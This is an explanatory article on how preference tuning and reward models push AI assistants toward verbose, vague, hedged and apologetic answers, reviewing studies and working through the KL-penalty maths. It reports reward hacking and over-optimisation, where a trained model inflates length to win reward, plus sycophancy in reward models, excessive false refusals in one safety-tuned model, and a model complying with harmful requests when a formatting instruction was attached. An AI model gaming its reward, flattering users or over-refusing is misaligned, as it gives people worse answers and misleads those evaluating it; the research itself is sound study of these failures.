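# Verbosity, hedging and apology in AI assistants trained on human preferences

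## What is preference tuning, and which changes of style are blamed on it?

Preference tuning is the part of a chatbot's training in which developers collect two or more answers to the same prompt, record which one a rater chooses, and adjust the chatbot to answer more like the chosen ones. The raters are people or, increasingly, other language models. Preference tuning is a large part of why assistants such as ChatGPT are pleasant to use. It is also blamed for answers that users complain are too long, vague, hedged, or needlessly apologetic.

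When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it acknowledged that the model was "often excessively verbose" and overused certain phrases, such as reminders that it was an OpenAI language model (OpenAI, 2022). It named two causes. The first was in the training data, because the trainers who ranked the answers preferred longer ones that looked more comprehensive. The second was over-optimisation, which means pushing a model so hard towards a high score that the score no longer tracks what people wanted from it. OpenAI cited two earlier papers on these problems but published no measurements of its own, and it has long since replaced the model. The preference for longer answers persists, though. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, found that the winners of pairwise comparisons were systematically longer than the losers.

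### The stages of training

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Lambert (2026) uses this example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to explain why further training is necessary.

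The classic method for that further training comes from InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The contractors wrote demonstrations, meaning good answers to real or invented prompts, and the model learned to predict those answers token by token. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
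2. **Comparisons and a reward model.** For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from the model. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The researchers then trained a second model, the reward model, to read a prompt and an answer and put out a single number that predicts which answer a contractor would choose.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The assistant wrote answers to another 31,000 or so prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model under training the policy, because for every prompt it amounts to a probability distribution over possible answers.

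OpenAI trained ChatGPT in the same three steps but collected the data differently. Its trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and were given model-written suggestions to work from. For the comparisons, OpenAI took messages from trainers' chats with the bot, sampled alternative replies, and had the trainers rank them.

The first step uses demonstrations, which teach the model one particular answer at a time, token by token. The second and third steps rely on comparisons between whole answers, and the losing answer gives the model an example of what to avoid. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to write down, so it is natural to suspect it when an assistant's manner changes.

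Human preference labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and that most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor because of cost. A rater who is torn between two answers still has to rank one first. If a superficial feature sways enough of these choices in the same direction, the reward model learns to predict that preference.

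### From choices to scores

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that is much older than chatbots. It turns two scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, then:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If A scores 1.4 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 0.4, and the formula gives A about a 60% chance of winning. Scores of 11.4 and 11.0 would give the same 60%, because only the difference matters.

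Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers six times in ten. The reward model fits their choices best when it scores the longer answer about 0.4 higher. A mild preference in the data, with four choices in ten going the other way, thus becomes a fixed bonus for every longer answer of that kind.

The policy then trains against these scores, with one restraint. In symbols, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

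E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives that answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model gave it before this stage began, and E is the average over prompts and answers. Training seeks the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Averaged over answers, the log term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, so researchers call this a KL penalty. The number β sets its strength. If the policy makes an answer ten times more likely than before, the penalty for that answer is about 2.3β (the natural logarithm of ten, times β), and the change is worthwhile only if it brings in more reward than that.

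Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation. A reward model is only roughly accurate even on answers like those the raters saw, and it is less accurate on answers unlike them. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. Researchers call it reward hacking when the policy gains reward through such flaws without giving better answers. The objective has no term for length, tone or doubt, so these affect training only through r, which reflects what the reward model learned from the raters' choices.

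Many developers now skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on the recorded pairs themselves. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model, so DPO has the same objective as training with a reward model but is simpler.

### The four habits

Take a question with a short answer: how long should an egg boil for a firm yolk? A plain reply would be "Ten to twelve minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water." An invented reply with all four habits at once might run like this:

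> I apologise for any confusion around egg timing! Eggs are a versatile food, and cooking them well involves a number of important considerations. Generally speaking, the ideal time may vary with several factors, so you might perhaps want to boil yours until it reaches a suitable firmness. Please note that I am not a professional chef and that results can differ from kitchen to kitchen. In short, timing matters, and the right time is the one that works for you!

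**Verbosity** is length that adds nothing the reader needs. The remark about eggs being versatile is verbose, and so is the closing summary in a reply that never gave an answer. But someone cooking at 3,000 metres needs to know that water boils at a lower temperature there and that the egg will take longer, so including this makes the reply longer without making it verbose. A program can count words more easily than it can tell which ones the reader needs.

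**Vagueness** means making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. The reply above refers to "several factors" without naming any, and it doesn't give a number of minutes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) suggest that raters may penalize vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong, but they don't present this as a finding. Breadth is sometimes appropriate. For example, a person who asks what to do with a dozen leftover eggs probably wants eight ideas at one line each.

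An answer can be verbose or vague without being both, though people tend to confuse the two. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote a sample answer of each kind about the benefits of exercise. The verbose one includes many specifics, such as jogging, thirty minutes a day and cortisol. The vague one is a twelve-word claim that exercise helps with weight, body composition, health and well-being. Shortening an assistant's answers will therefore not necessarily make them more specific.

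**Over-hedging** means using more weakeners or caveats than the model's uncertainty or the risk to the user warrants, as in InstructGPT's long reply about why nobody can predict what a cannonball does to a pumpkin. A weakener is a word that lowers the stated confidence in a claim, such as "may" or "perhaps" (a strengthener, such as "certainly", raises it). A caveat is an added warning, disclaimer or qualification, and it need not express doubt about the answer. The line about not being a professional chef, for example, casts no doubt on the ten minutes. Weakeners and caveats are useful when the doubt or risk is real. An assistant cannot know whether an egg that has been in the fridge for six weeks is safe to eat, and it should say so. Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right. Over-hedging is harder to measure than length because judging it depends on how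 much the model could have known.

**Needless apology** is an apology made when the assistant has made no mistake, such as apologizing for confusion about egg timing when nobody was confused. If the assistant had recommended four minutes the day before and the user had ended up with a runny yolk, it would be appropriate to apologize and give the right time.

### Why a habit alone does not convict the preference data

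A finished assistant has been through much more than preference tuning, and each of the other steps can leave a manner behind.

The obvious alternative explanation for these changes of style is the demonstrations used in fine-tuning, most of which people no longer write. The fine-tuning set for Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, holds about a million examples. Lambert describes it as primarily synthetic, generated by models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Those models had already been through preference tuning, so a model trained on their output could become long-winded before its own preference tuning began. Any preference data responsible would then be the data used to tune the earlier models.

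Safety training may also be to blame, and preference tuning can correct some of its effects. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports on a Hausa model that refused too many harmless requests after fine-tuning on demonstrations. Adding DPO lowered the rate of false refusals to 11%, close to the untuned model's rate, and the model still refused every harmful prompt, though the wording of those refusals got worse. The study covers only one language and one kind of data, but it shows that caution need not come from preference comparisons.

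Developers can also shape replies through system prompts, standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation and often hidden from the user. Lambert notes that developers use them to patch behaviours. A disclaimer in every reply may come from a single line of the prompt. The leading laboratories' training recipes have also grown longer, and may include reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and a final stage in which one model learns from several specialist models.

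To blame preference data for a habit, then, one has to compare the same model before and after the preference stage. A few open projects make this possible by publishing a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage. The comparisons do not all point the same way, even within one model, OLMo 3.1 32B from the Allen Institute:

- Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree" and checked how often a model gave the most common answer among 105 models. For the base model the figure was 23%. It jumped to 54% after supervised fine-tuning and then barely moved (58% after DPO, 57% after reinforcement learning).
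- *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measured how far a user's stated opinion pulls a model into agreement. In this case the sharpest rise came at DPO, from +19 to +42.

So demonstrations did most to make this model's answers conventional, and the preference stage did most to make it agreeable. But base models barely answer questions at all, so part of the jump in conventionality comes from the model learning to reply. Some of what looks like a product of tuning was also there after pretraining. When Parikh looked at the probabilities inside the base models instead of their replies, they already ranked the most common answer first in 56–68% of the categories, against 17% by chance.

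*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) links verbosity to preference tuning by comparing OLMo 2 before and after direct preference optimization (DPO). After DPO, the model gave wordier replies to bare greetings such as "Hi" and began putting section titles in bold. However, the preferences came from GPT-4o rather than human raters. OLMo 2's developers had it grade answers sampled from 20 language models, which produced 378,341 preference pairs.

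This kind of comparison shows only that the change happened during the preference stage. Researchers have to change the data and train again to show which pairs caused it. Xiao and Aranguri did this for a more dangerous behaviour: the model complied with harmful requests when a harmless formatting instruction was attached. Removing the most suspect pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs reduced it by 78%. They did not run the same test for wordiness because each test requires a full retraining run.

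Open checkpoints may also be poor stand-ins for the commercial assistants that people complain about. *Not X, but When* (2026) tracked one writing tic in Mandarin and found it 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters in commercial models. In twelve open checkpoints, some from before preference tuning and some from after, the range was 0 to 1.41. Whatever produces the tic seems to be weak or missing in the training of the open models. The intermediate checkpoints that could settle the matter for ChatGPT or Claude belong to the companies that trained them, so outsiders have to argue by analogy with other models.

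## Why do human raters and reward models favour longer answers?

Longer answers tend to win in preference datasets generally, not only in the clinical comparisons mentioned earlier. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) credits this finding to Singhal and colleagues, and adds that length is one of the dominant style factors in large public votes on chatbots' answers. These results don't show whether raters liked length itself or something that tends to come with it, such as more information or the appearance of thoroughness.

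### What length signals to a rater

Some of the cleanest evidence about people comes from scientific refereeing. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. The researchers lengthened ten referee reports by hand without adding any new information. They copied in the abstract of the paper under review, repeated the summary under other headings, and wrote out the multiple-choice ratings as text. The average report grew from 268 words to 755.

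The researchers then randomly assigned 458 experienced referees to score either the original or the padded version of one report. The padded versions scored about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. The referees also rated four qualities on five-point scales. The largest gap, 0.83 points, was for whether the report covered everything it should, while the gap for whether its writer had understood the paper was only 0.25 points. The padding seems to have raised scores mostly by making the reports look complete, which fits OpenAI's explanation of ChatGPT's verbosity.

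Longer answers can also score higher when the judge has no preference for length. Some developers score answers against a rubric, a checklist that a judge works through, and a longer answer has more chances to mention what is on the list. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a result from Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90.2% of the rubric's weight went to items that an answer satisfies by including something. Longer answers satisfied more of these items but did no better on items that required leaving something out. Training against the rubric made the answers longer.

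### The cost of checking

A rater can see an answer's length at a glance, but checking whether it is true takes work. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate answers for overall quality and asked another to check them for ten kinds of error, looking up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The second group earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical rater spent less than three minutes on each pair.

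The raters agreed closely on whether an answer had refused the request (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and less closely on whether it contained factual errors (0.64). Refusals also lowered the overall quality scores far more than factual errors did. One would expect both results from people who judge by what they can see quickly.

A confident tone made raters less likely to notice errors. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or authoritatively, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful check of a subset. They found factual errors in 24.6% of the authoritative answers, while the crowdworkers reported them in 2.2%. For the cautious answers, the figures were 12.5% and 7.1%. The researchers knew what they were testing when they did their check. The cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims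 that could be wrong, so the comparison partly mixes the effects of tone and length. The models, such as Llama 2 and Falcon, are long out of date, but the result is about the people reading their answers.

Raters' general impressions of an answer also affect how they judge its specific qualities. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters an answer that belonged to a different question, the raters correctly marked it down for relevance, but they also marked it down for factual accuracy, although an off-topic answer can be true. If length creates a good first impression, it could plausibly raise an answer's marks on qualities unrelated to length.

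In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested directly how length affects trust. In the relevant experiments, 179 people each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Each answer came with a long explanation, a short one, or only a statement of how sure the model was. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the bare statements had about nine words.

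Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted the answers more when the explanations were longer. The data were 25 times as likely if length had an effect as if it had none (a Bayes factor of 25). But the extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this with the probability that a person gives a correct answer more confidence than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, and the evidence moderately favoured no difference between them. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, so they contained information about which answers were correct that the explanations did not convey.

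Steyvers and colleagues conclude that participants processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, and neither do many raters who compare answers about law or physics. But the participants judged answers one at a time, and for accuracy rather than preference. Steyvers and colleagues offer the link to preference data only as one hypothesis.

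### When the extra words are worth having

A preference for longer answers can be reasonable. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that longer answers are preferred mainly because they contain more information. They split the quality of an answer into desirability, which covers things like correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and information mass, which is the amount of information in the answer. They measure information mass by conditional entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the text is given the question). Repeating a paragraph adds very little entropy, because the second copy is easy to predict from the first.

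In one test, GPT-4 wrote answers in several styles and then judged them against its ordinary answers. Answers consisting of the same text pasted three times lost more often than they won, as did answers that GPT-4 had deliberately filled with broad, unrelated details. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which in turn beat concise ones. A prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate against its ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

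This is good evidence that GPT-4 was not judging by length alone. It is weaker evidence about people, since GPT-4 was the judge in all these tests. Entropy is also an imperfect measure of useful information, because surprising text can be useless. The padding in these tests was crude, too. Goldberg and colleagues' padding also relied heavily on repetition, yet it raised human experts' scores, possibly because they spread the repetition around the report and each referee saw only one version of the report.

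Hosking and colleagues found that the human preference for longer answers also has a limit, with quality ratings rising with length only until repetition became a problem. This pattern is compatible with both explanations, since the extra words before that point may be informative or may only look informative, and a plot of ratings against length doesn't show which.

People also want different amounts of detail, but a reward model of the kind described earlier cannot represent this because it gives each answer one score for everybody. Suppose six out of ten raters always prefer the longer answer and the other four always prefer the shorter one. The dataset looks the same as if all ten had a mild preference for length, and the reward model learns the same bonus of 0.4 points. Training then pushes the assistant towards longer answers for all ten.

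One remedy is to tell the reward model what the user likes. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented user profiles that specified a taste for verbose or concise answers, along with other styles and values. With no profile, the reward models and language-model judges favoured verbose and confident answers. With a full profile, the best of them picked the answer that suited the user about 75% of the time, compared with more than 99% when given only the relevant preferences. Since the profiles are synthetic, these figures don't show how many real users want brevity. They do suggest that reward models favour longer answers by default and have trouble picking out the preference that should override that default.

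### Separating length from what comes with it

Preference data from ordinary conversations cannot show whether a reward model has learned to value information or length. Suppose raters choose an answer with three useful steps over a shorter answer with one. A reward model that counts steps and one that counts words would both predict this choice and show the same correlation between length and score. More data of the same kind does not help much if length and content keep rising together. Statistical controls can remove some of the overlap, but only for qualities that researchers have measured.

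The alternative is to compare two versions of the same answer that differ in one feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They used a procedure called RATE, from Reber and colleagues, which works as follows for length:

1. GPT-4o writes an answer to a question.
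2. GPT-4o rewrites the answer to make it longer, with instructions to change nothing else.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the longer version to make it shorter again, with the same restriction.

The comparison is between the second and third versions. It excludes the original because rewriting can leave traces of its own, and a reward model might respond to these instead of the length. Both remaining versions have been rewritten, so these traces should roughly cancel out. This precaution is sensible because *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models systematically raise or lower their scores according to how closely an answer resembles a particular language model's writing style.

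Bharadwaj and colleagues made 100 pairs for each feature. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged them. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference. For four of the features, these people were crowdworkers who had passed a test for AI-related tasks and had to explain each choice in writing. The vagueness questions were mostly about language-processing research, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves.

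They report two measures. For pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the reward model gives the exaggerated version the higher score, and 0 if it does not. Let hᵢ be 1 if the human majority prefers the exaggerated version, and 0 if it does not. Over N pairs:

Skew = (1/N) · Σ mᵢ

Miscalibration = (1/N) · Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Skew is how often the reward model favours the exaggerated version. Ideally it matches the human skew, which need not be 50%. Miscalibration is how often the model and the human majority disagree about a pair, and is ideally zero.

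A reward model can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them on many pairs. If people prefer the exaggerated version in one half of the pairs and the model prefers it in the other half, both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on every pair. For sycophancy, the reward models favoured the agreeable versions about as often as people did, but disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs.

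### Where the models and the people parted

The reward models favoured the longer version 60.1% of the time, while the human majority favoured it in only 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority (33.7%). On length, then, the models leaned the opposite way from humans rather than just exaggerating a human preference.

The models' strongest preference in the results was for structure, with the list-like version favoured 89.5% of the time. This is also the least worrying result, because people liked the lists about as often, and the models' choices differed from theirs on only 12.6% of the pairs.

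The models favoured the jargon-heavy version nearly half the time (47.5%), far more often than people did (20.9%). Miscalibration was above 50% for both jargon and vagueness, so a coin toss would have predicted the human majority at least as well. Across all five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The language-model judges had similar problems, favouring sycophantic answers roughly 75–85% of the time, against about 50% for people.

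Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured the correlation between the amount of each feature and the choices on these rewritten pairs. Averaged over the five features, it was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models, so people slightly disfavoured the exaggerated features and the models moderately favoured them. The results varied widely by feature, and people did like lists, but the opposite signs matter more than the difference in size.

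The reward models' training data help to explain this. All four were trained on Skywork, a collection of human and synthetic preferences, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. But when the researchers tested jargon on its own, people rejected it in about four pairs out of five. Technical terms in ordinary answers often accompany real expertise, so the raters were probably rewarding the expertise, and the reward models learned to favour the terms as well.

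The models chose lists 89.5% of the time, and people chose them about as often in the rewritten pairs, where other differences had been removed. In the training data, when only one answer was a list, it won 65.5% of the time. The models may have learned what raters prefer when all else is equal, which this raw tally understated. Comparing the models with the training data alone would have overstated their error on lists and understated it on jargon.

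The length result seems to conflict with the trial on referee reports, where padding raised the scores. The different settings might explain this. The referees saw only one version of a report, so nothing drew attention to the padding. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters saw two versions of nearly the same answer side by side and had to justify their choice. Ordinary preference labelling is in between, because the rater sees two answers but they usually differ in many ways. None of these experiments varied the presentation alone, so this explanation remains a guess.

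### How much weight the rewrites can bear

The method depends on the rewriter changing only what it was told to change, which the rewriter does not quite do. In the exercise example described earlier, the longer version also adds facts and is harder to read. People who preferred the shorter version may have been rejecting dense prose as much as length.

Removing a feature also seems harder than adding it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had language models grade rewrites on a ten-point scale. With plain instructions, rewrites that added a feature scored 9.38 and rewrites that removed one scored 7.97. A more careful procedure almost closed the gap, with scores of 9.60 and 9.32. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, the shorter version comes from a removal step, so some of the padding may remain.

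The human verdicts on length are shaky too. The published agreement rate implies that all three raters agreed on only 14 of the 89 pairs. Three people choosing by coin toss would all agree on about 22, or somewhat fewer if they could also call a tie, as these raters could. For vagueness, the same calculation gives 56 unanimous pairs out of 98, though the researchers did those ratings themselves. Overall, the votes on length favoured the shorter versions, but the majority vote on any single pair is a weak standard for judging a reward model.

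With about 90 pairs per feature, each percentage is also uncertain by roughly ten points either way. The human preference for shorter versions still holds, but the reward models' 60.1% is only just distinguishable from an even split. Using four models adds little certainty because they share their training data. The difference between people and models on length is therefore better established than the exact size of the models' preference. The questions were all in English and had no follow-up turns.

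*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) also uses RATE-style lengthening, testing reward models on 300 pairs. *BiasReducer* (2026) draws its test set from 140,000 recorded human votes instead of rewriting answers. The set covers cases where the voter preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted answer. The answers and votes are natural, but a short answer may have won because it was correct, so these pairs don't isolate length as rewriting tries to.

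### Retraining the reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models by training them further on new data. They looked for training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon or padding, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. The preferred answer stayed the same, so the feature always appeared in the losing answer. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature, and added some ordinary conversations to the sets for structure and jargon.

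Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. The average hides large differences between the features, as Bharadwaj and colleagues' own confidence intervals show:

| Feature | Change in skew, in points (95% interval) | Change in miscalibration, in points (95% interval) |
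|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Retraining clearly helped with vagueness and jargon. For length, the models favoured the longer version less often, but they hardly got better at predicting when people would prefer the shorter one, and the small improvement could easily be chance. This might be expected because the longer answer always loses in the training pairs, so the models learn to mark length down in general and see no examples where the extra length makes an answer better. The human votes on length were also unreliable, which would make any real improvement harder to detect.

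Before the correction, the reward models did not favour structure or sycophancy more than people did. Lowering their scores for these features, if anything, moved them further from people's choices, though neither change is statistically clear. A correction needs to aim for the human skew, or it can remove a preference that people have.

Retraining on length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the skew for length to 45.2%, still above the human figure of 33.7%. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train an assistant with the corrected reward models, so they did not test whether its answers would become shorter or more specific.

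### Newer reward models can err the other way

The closest study to a replication so far is by Fein and colleagues, who tested five reward models in 2026, including the one then at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They used school-level maths problems, where an answer can grow longer without becoming more correct. For each problem they collected a wrong solution, a correct solution of similar length, and a padded version of the correct solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the padded ones 477.

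A reward model should score the correct solution above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded. None of the five models did this. The oldest, which OpenAssistant released in 2023, could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length. It scored the correct solution higher most of the time once that solution was padded, so it was responding to length.

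Several of the newer models had the opposite problem. They were less likely to pick the correct solution when it was padded, and sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues point out that the developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbose answers, and suggest that this can overcorrect. The test used no human raters, and a small language model wrote the padding, so it doesn't show how people would have judged these solutions. But the results mean one can no longer assume that a reward model favours longer answers. Its preference depends on its training data, and two reward models in use at the same time can push an assistant's answers in opposite directions.

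## How does training turn that preference into longer answers?

A slight preference for length in a reward model can make an assistant trained against it give much longer answers. This follows from the training objective described earlier, the average reward minus a KL penalty. The objective has an exact solution, so one can calculate how much longer the answers should get for a given preference.

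### The best policy under a KL penalty

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, give the solution for an objective that also penalises length. Without that extra penalty, the best policy for a prompt x is:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The new probability of each answer is its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(reward/β), then divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

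To see why this policy is the best one, rearrange the formula to get the reward on its own:

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective gives the following value for any policy π:

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so no other policy does as well.

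Training's effect on length depends on how it changes the odds of one answer against another. If answer A scores d higher than answer B, training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(d/β), while the raters' odds of choosing A were only e^d. Developers usually set β well below one, so the multiplier is much larger than the raters' odds. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is the raters' odds raised to the tenth power.

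### A worked example

Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time when it has 100 more tokens. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 55% corresponds to a score difference of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, so the reward model adds about 0.002 for each token. Suppose also that the lengths of the starting model's answers to a prompt are normally distributed, with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 60, and that the rest of the reward is independent of length.

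Multiplying a normal distribution of lengths ℓ by e^(kℓ) gives another normal distribution with the same spread and a mean higher by k times the variance. With β = 0.1, k is 0.002/0.1 = 0.02. The variance is 60² = 3,600, so the mean rises by 72 tokens. Halving β doubles k, so the mean rises by 144 tokens instead.

| | Mean length | Odds multiplier for 100 extra tokens | Starting answers at least as long as the mean |
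|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| β = 0.1 | 272 | 7.4 | 12% |
| β = 0.05 | 344 | 55 | 1% |

Raters gain very little from the extra length. They prefer a 272-token answer to an equally good 200-token one about 54% of the time, and a 344-token answer to the same 200-token one about 57% of the time.

The same assumptions give a rough rule for predicting growth in length from the preference data. If raters compare pairs of answers that the starting model wrote, the winners will be longer than the losers by about the slope times the variance, which here is 7.2 tokens. Training raises the mean length by that gap divided by β, which adds 72 tokens at β = 0.1.

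Real training differs from this example in several ways. The bonus per token is unlikely to be constant, since Hosking and colleagues found that ratings stopped rising with length once repetition became a problem. Answer lengths often have a long right tail, which would increase the growth because the longest answers gain the most from the multiplication. The growth also depends on the spread of lengths. With a standard deviation of 30 tokens instead of 60, the mean would rise by only 18 tokens at β = 0.1. If better answers tend to be longer, training will also lengthen answers for that reason, and users may welcome the change.

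The example also assumes that the reward model has copied the raters' preference exactly and that training runs until it reaches the best policy. Developers usually stop earlier, and the formula doesn't show which improvements come first. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that training shifts towards surface features such as verbosity because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. If that is right, an assistant may become wordier early in training and improve in other ways later, if at all.

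### Three early experiments

In *A Long Way to Go*, the classic study of this effect, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained assistants on three datasets and tried to work out how much of the improvement came from length. They used Llama models with seven billion parameters, now obsolete, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

The datasets differ in where the preferences came from. WebGPT has human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack has technical questions from Stack Exchange, with upvotes used as a proxy for preferences. RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, one of them after an instruction designed to make that answer worse.

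| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer answer won in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |

Singhal and colleagues calculated the correlations between length and reward within sets of eight answers to the same prompt, so the correlations don't simply reflect some questions needing longer answers. WebGPT's data had the weakest preference for length, but its reward model had the strongest correlation and its answers grew the most. Answers in the Stack setting were already close to the maximum length before PPO, so they had little room to grow.

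The researchers looked for an explanation in how the reward models learned. On most training pairs, the scores for the two answers stayed close, which suggests that the models had trouble learning from those pairs. When a model scored one answer much higher, it was usually the longer one, even when the raters had chosen the other.

They then asked how much of the reward gain would remain if length stayed the same. They sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each band. These within-band gains made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from answers shifting into longer bands.

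The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training were of similar length. A second run with a stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, and 15% of the gain in that run came without extra length. In both runs, most of the gain on WebGPT came with longer answers.

### Rewarding length alone

Singhal and colleagues next removed the learned reward model and rewarded length directly. For an answer of ℓ tokens and a target of L tokens, the reward was:

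R = 1 − |ℓ/L − 1|

The reward is highest when the answer reaches a target length, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. It does not depend on whether the answer is correct or even relevant.

A panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models compared each trained assistant's answers with the starting model's. The assistants trained for length alone won 56% of the comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. The assistants trained on the learned reward won 58%, 58% and 63%. By this measure, the reward models added almost nothing beyond what a simple length target achieved.

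To test whether the annotators were just choosing longer answers, Singhal and colleagues had the starting model write eight answers to each prompt and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while those from the assistant trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length had therefore changed something else about the answers. They suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the assistant filled the space with more description instead. Removing the penalty made the WebGPT answers longer (167 tokens), but they won less often (53%), as this explanation would predict.

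### Finding the source of the growth

The increase in length could come from the reward model or from the reinforcement learning itself. Singhal and colleagues tried to separate the two by changing one part of the process at a time.

"A Long Way to Go" tested four changes to reinforcement learning with PPO: tripling the KL penalty, rescaling the rewards, subtracting a penalty for length, and excluding overlong answers from training. Most made the answers shorter than standard PPO did, but the answers were still longer than before training in every run that worked. The length penalty and the exclusion of long answers often stopped the reward from rising at all.

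The formula predicts that tripling the KL penalty will cut the growth in answer length to a third. On WebGPT, growth fell further, from 130 tokens to 20, but on RLCD it didn't fall (35 tokens before the change and 38 after). The runs lasted only 150 to 200 steps and may not have got close to the best policy, so the formula seems to be a poor guide to the exact length of a particular model's answers.

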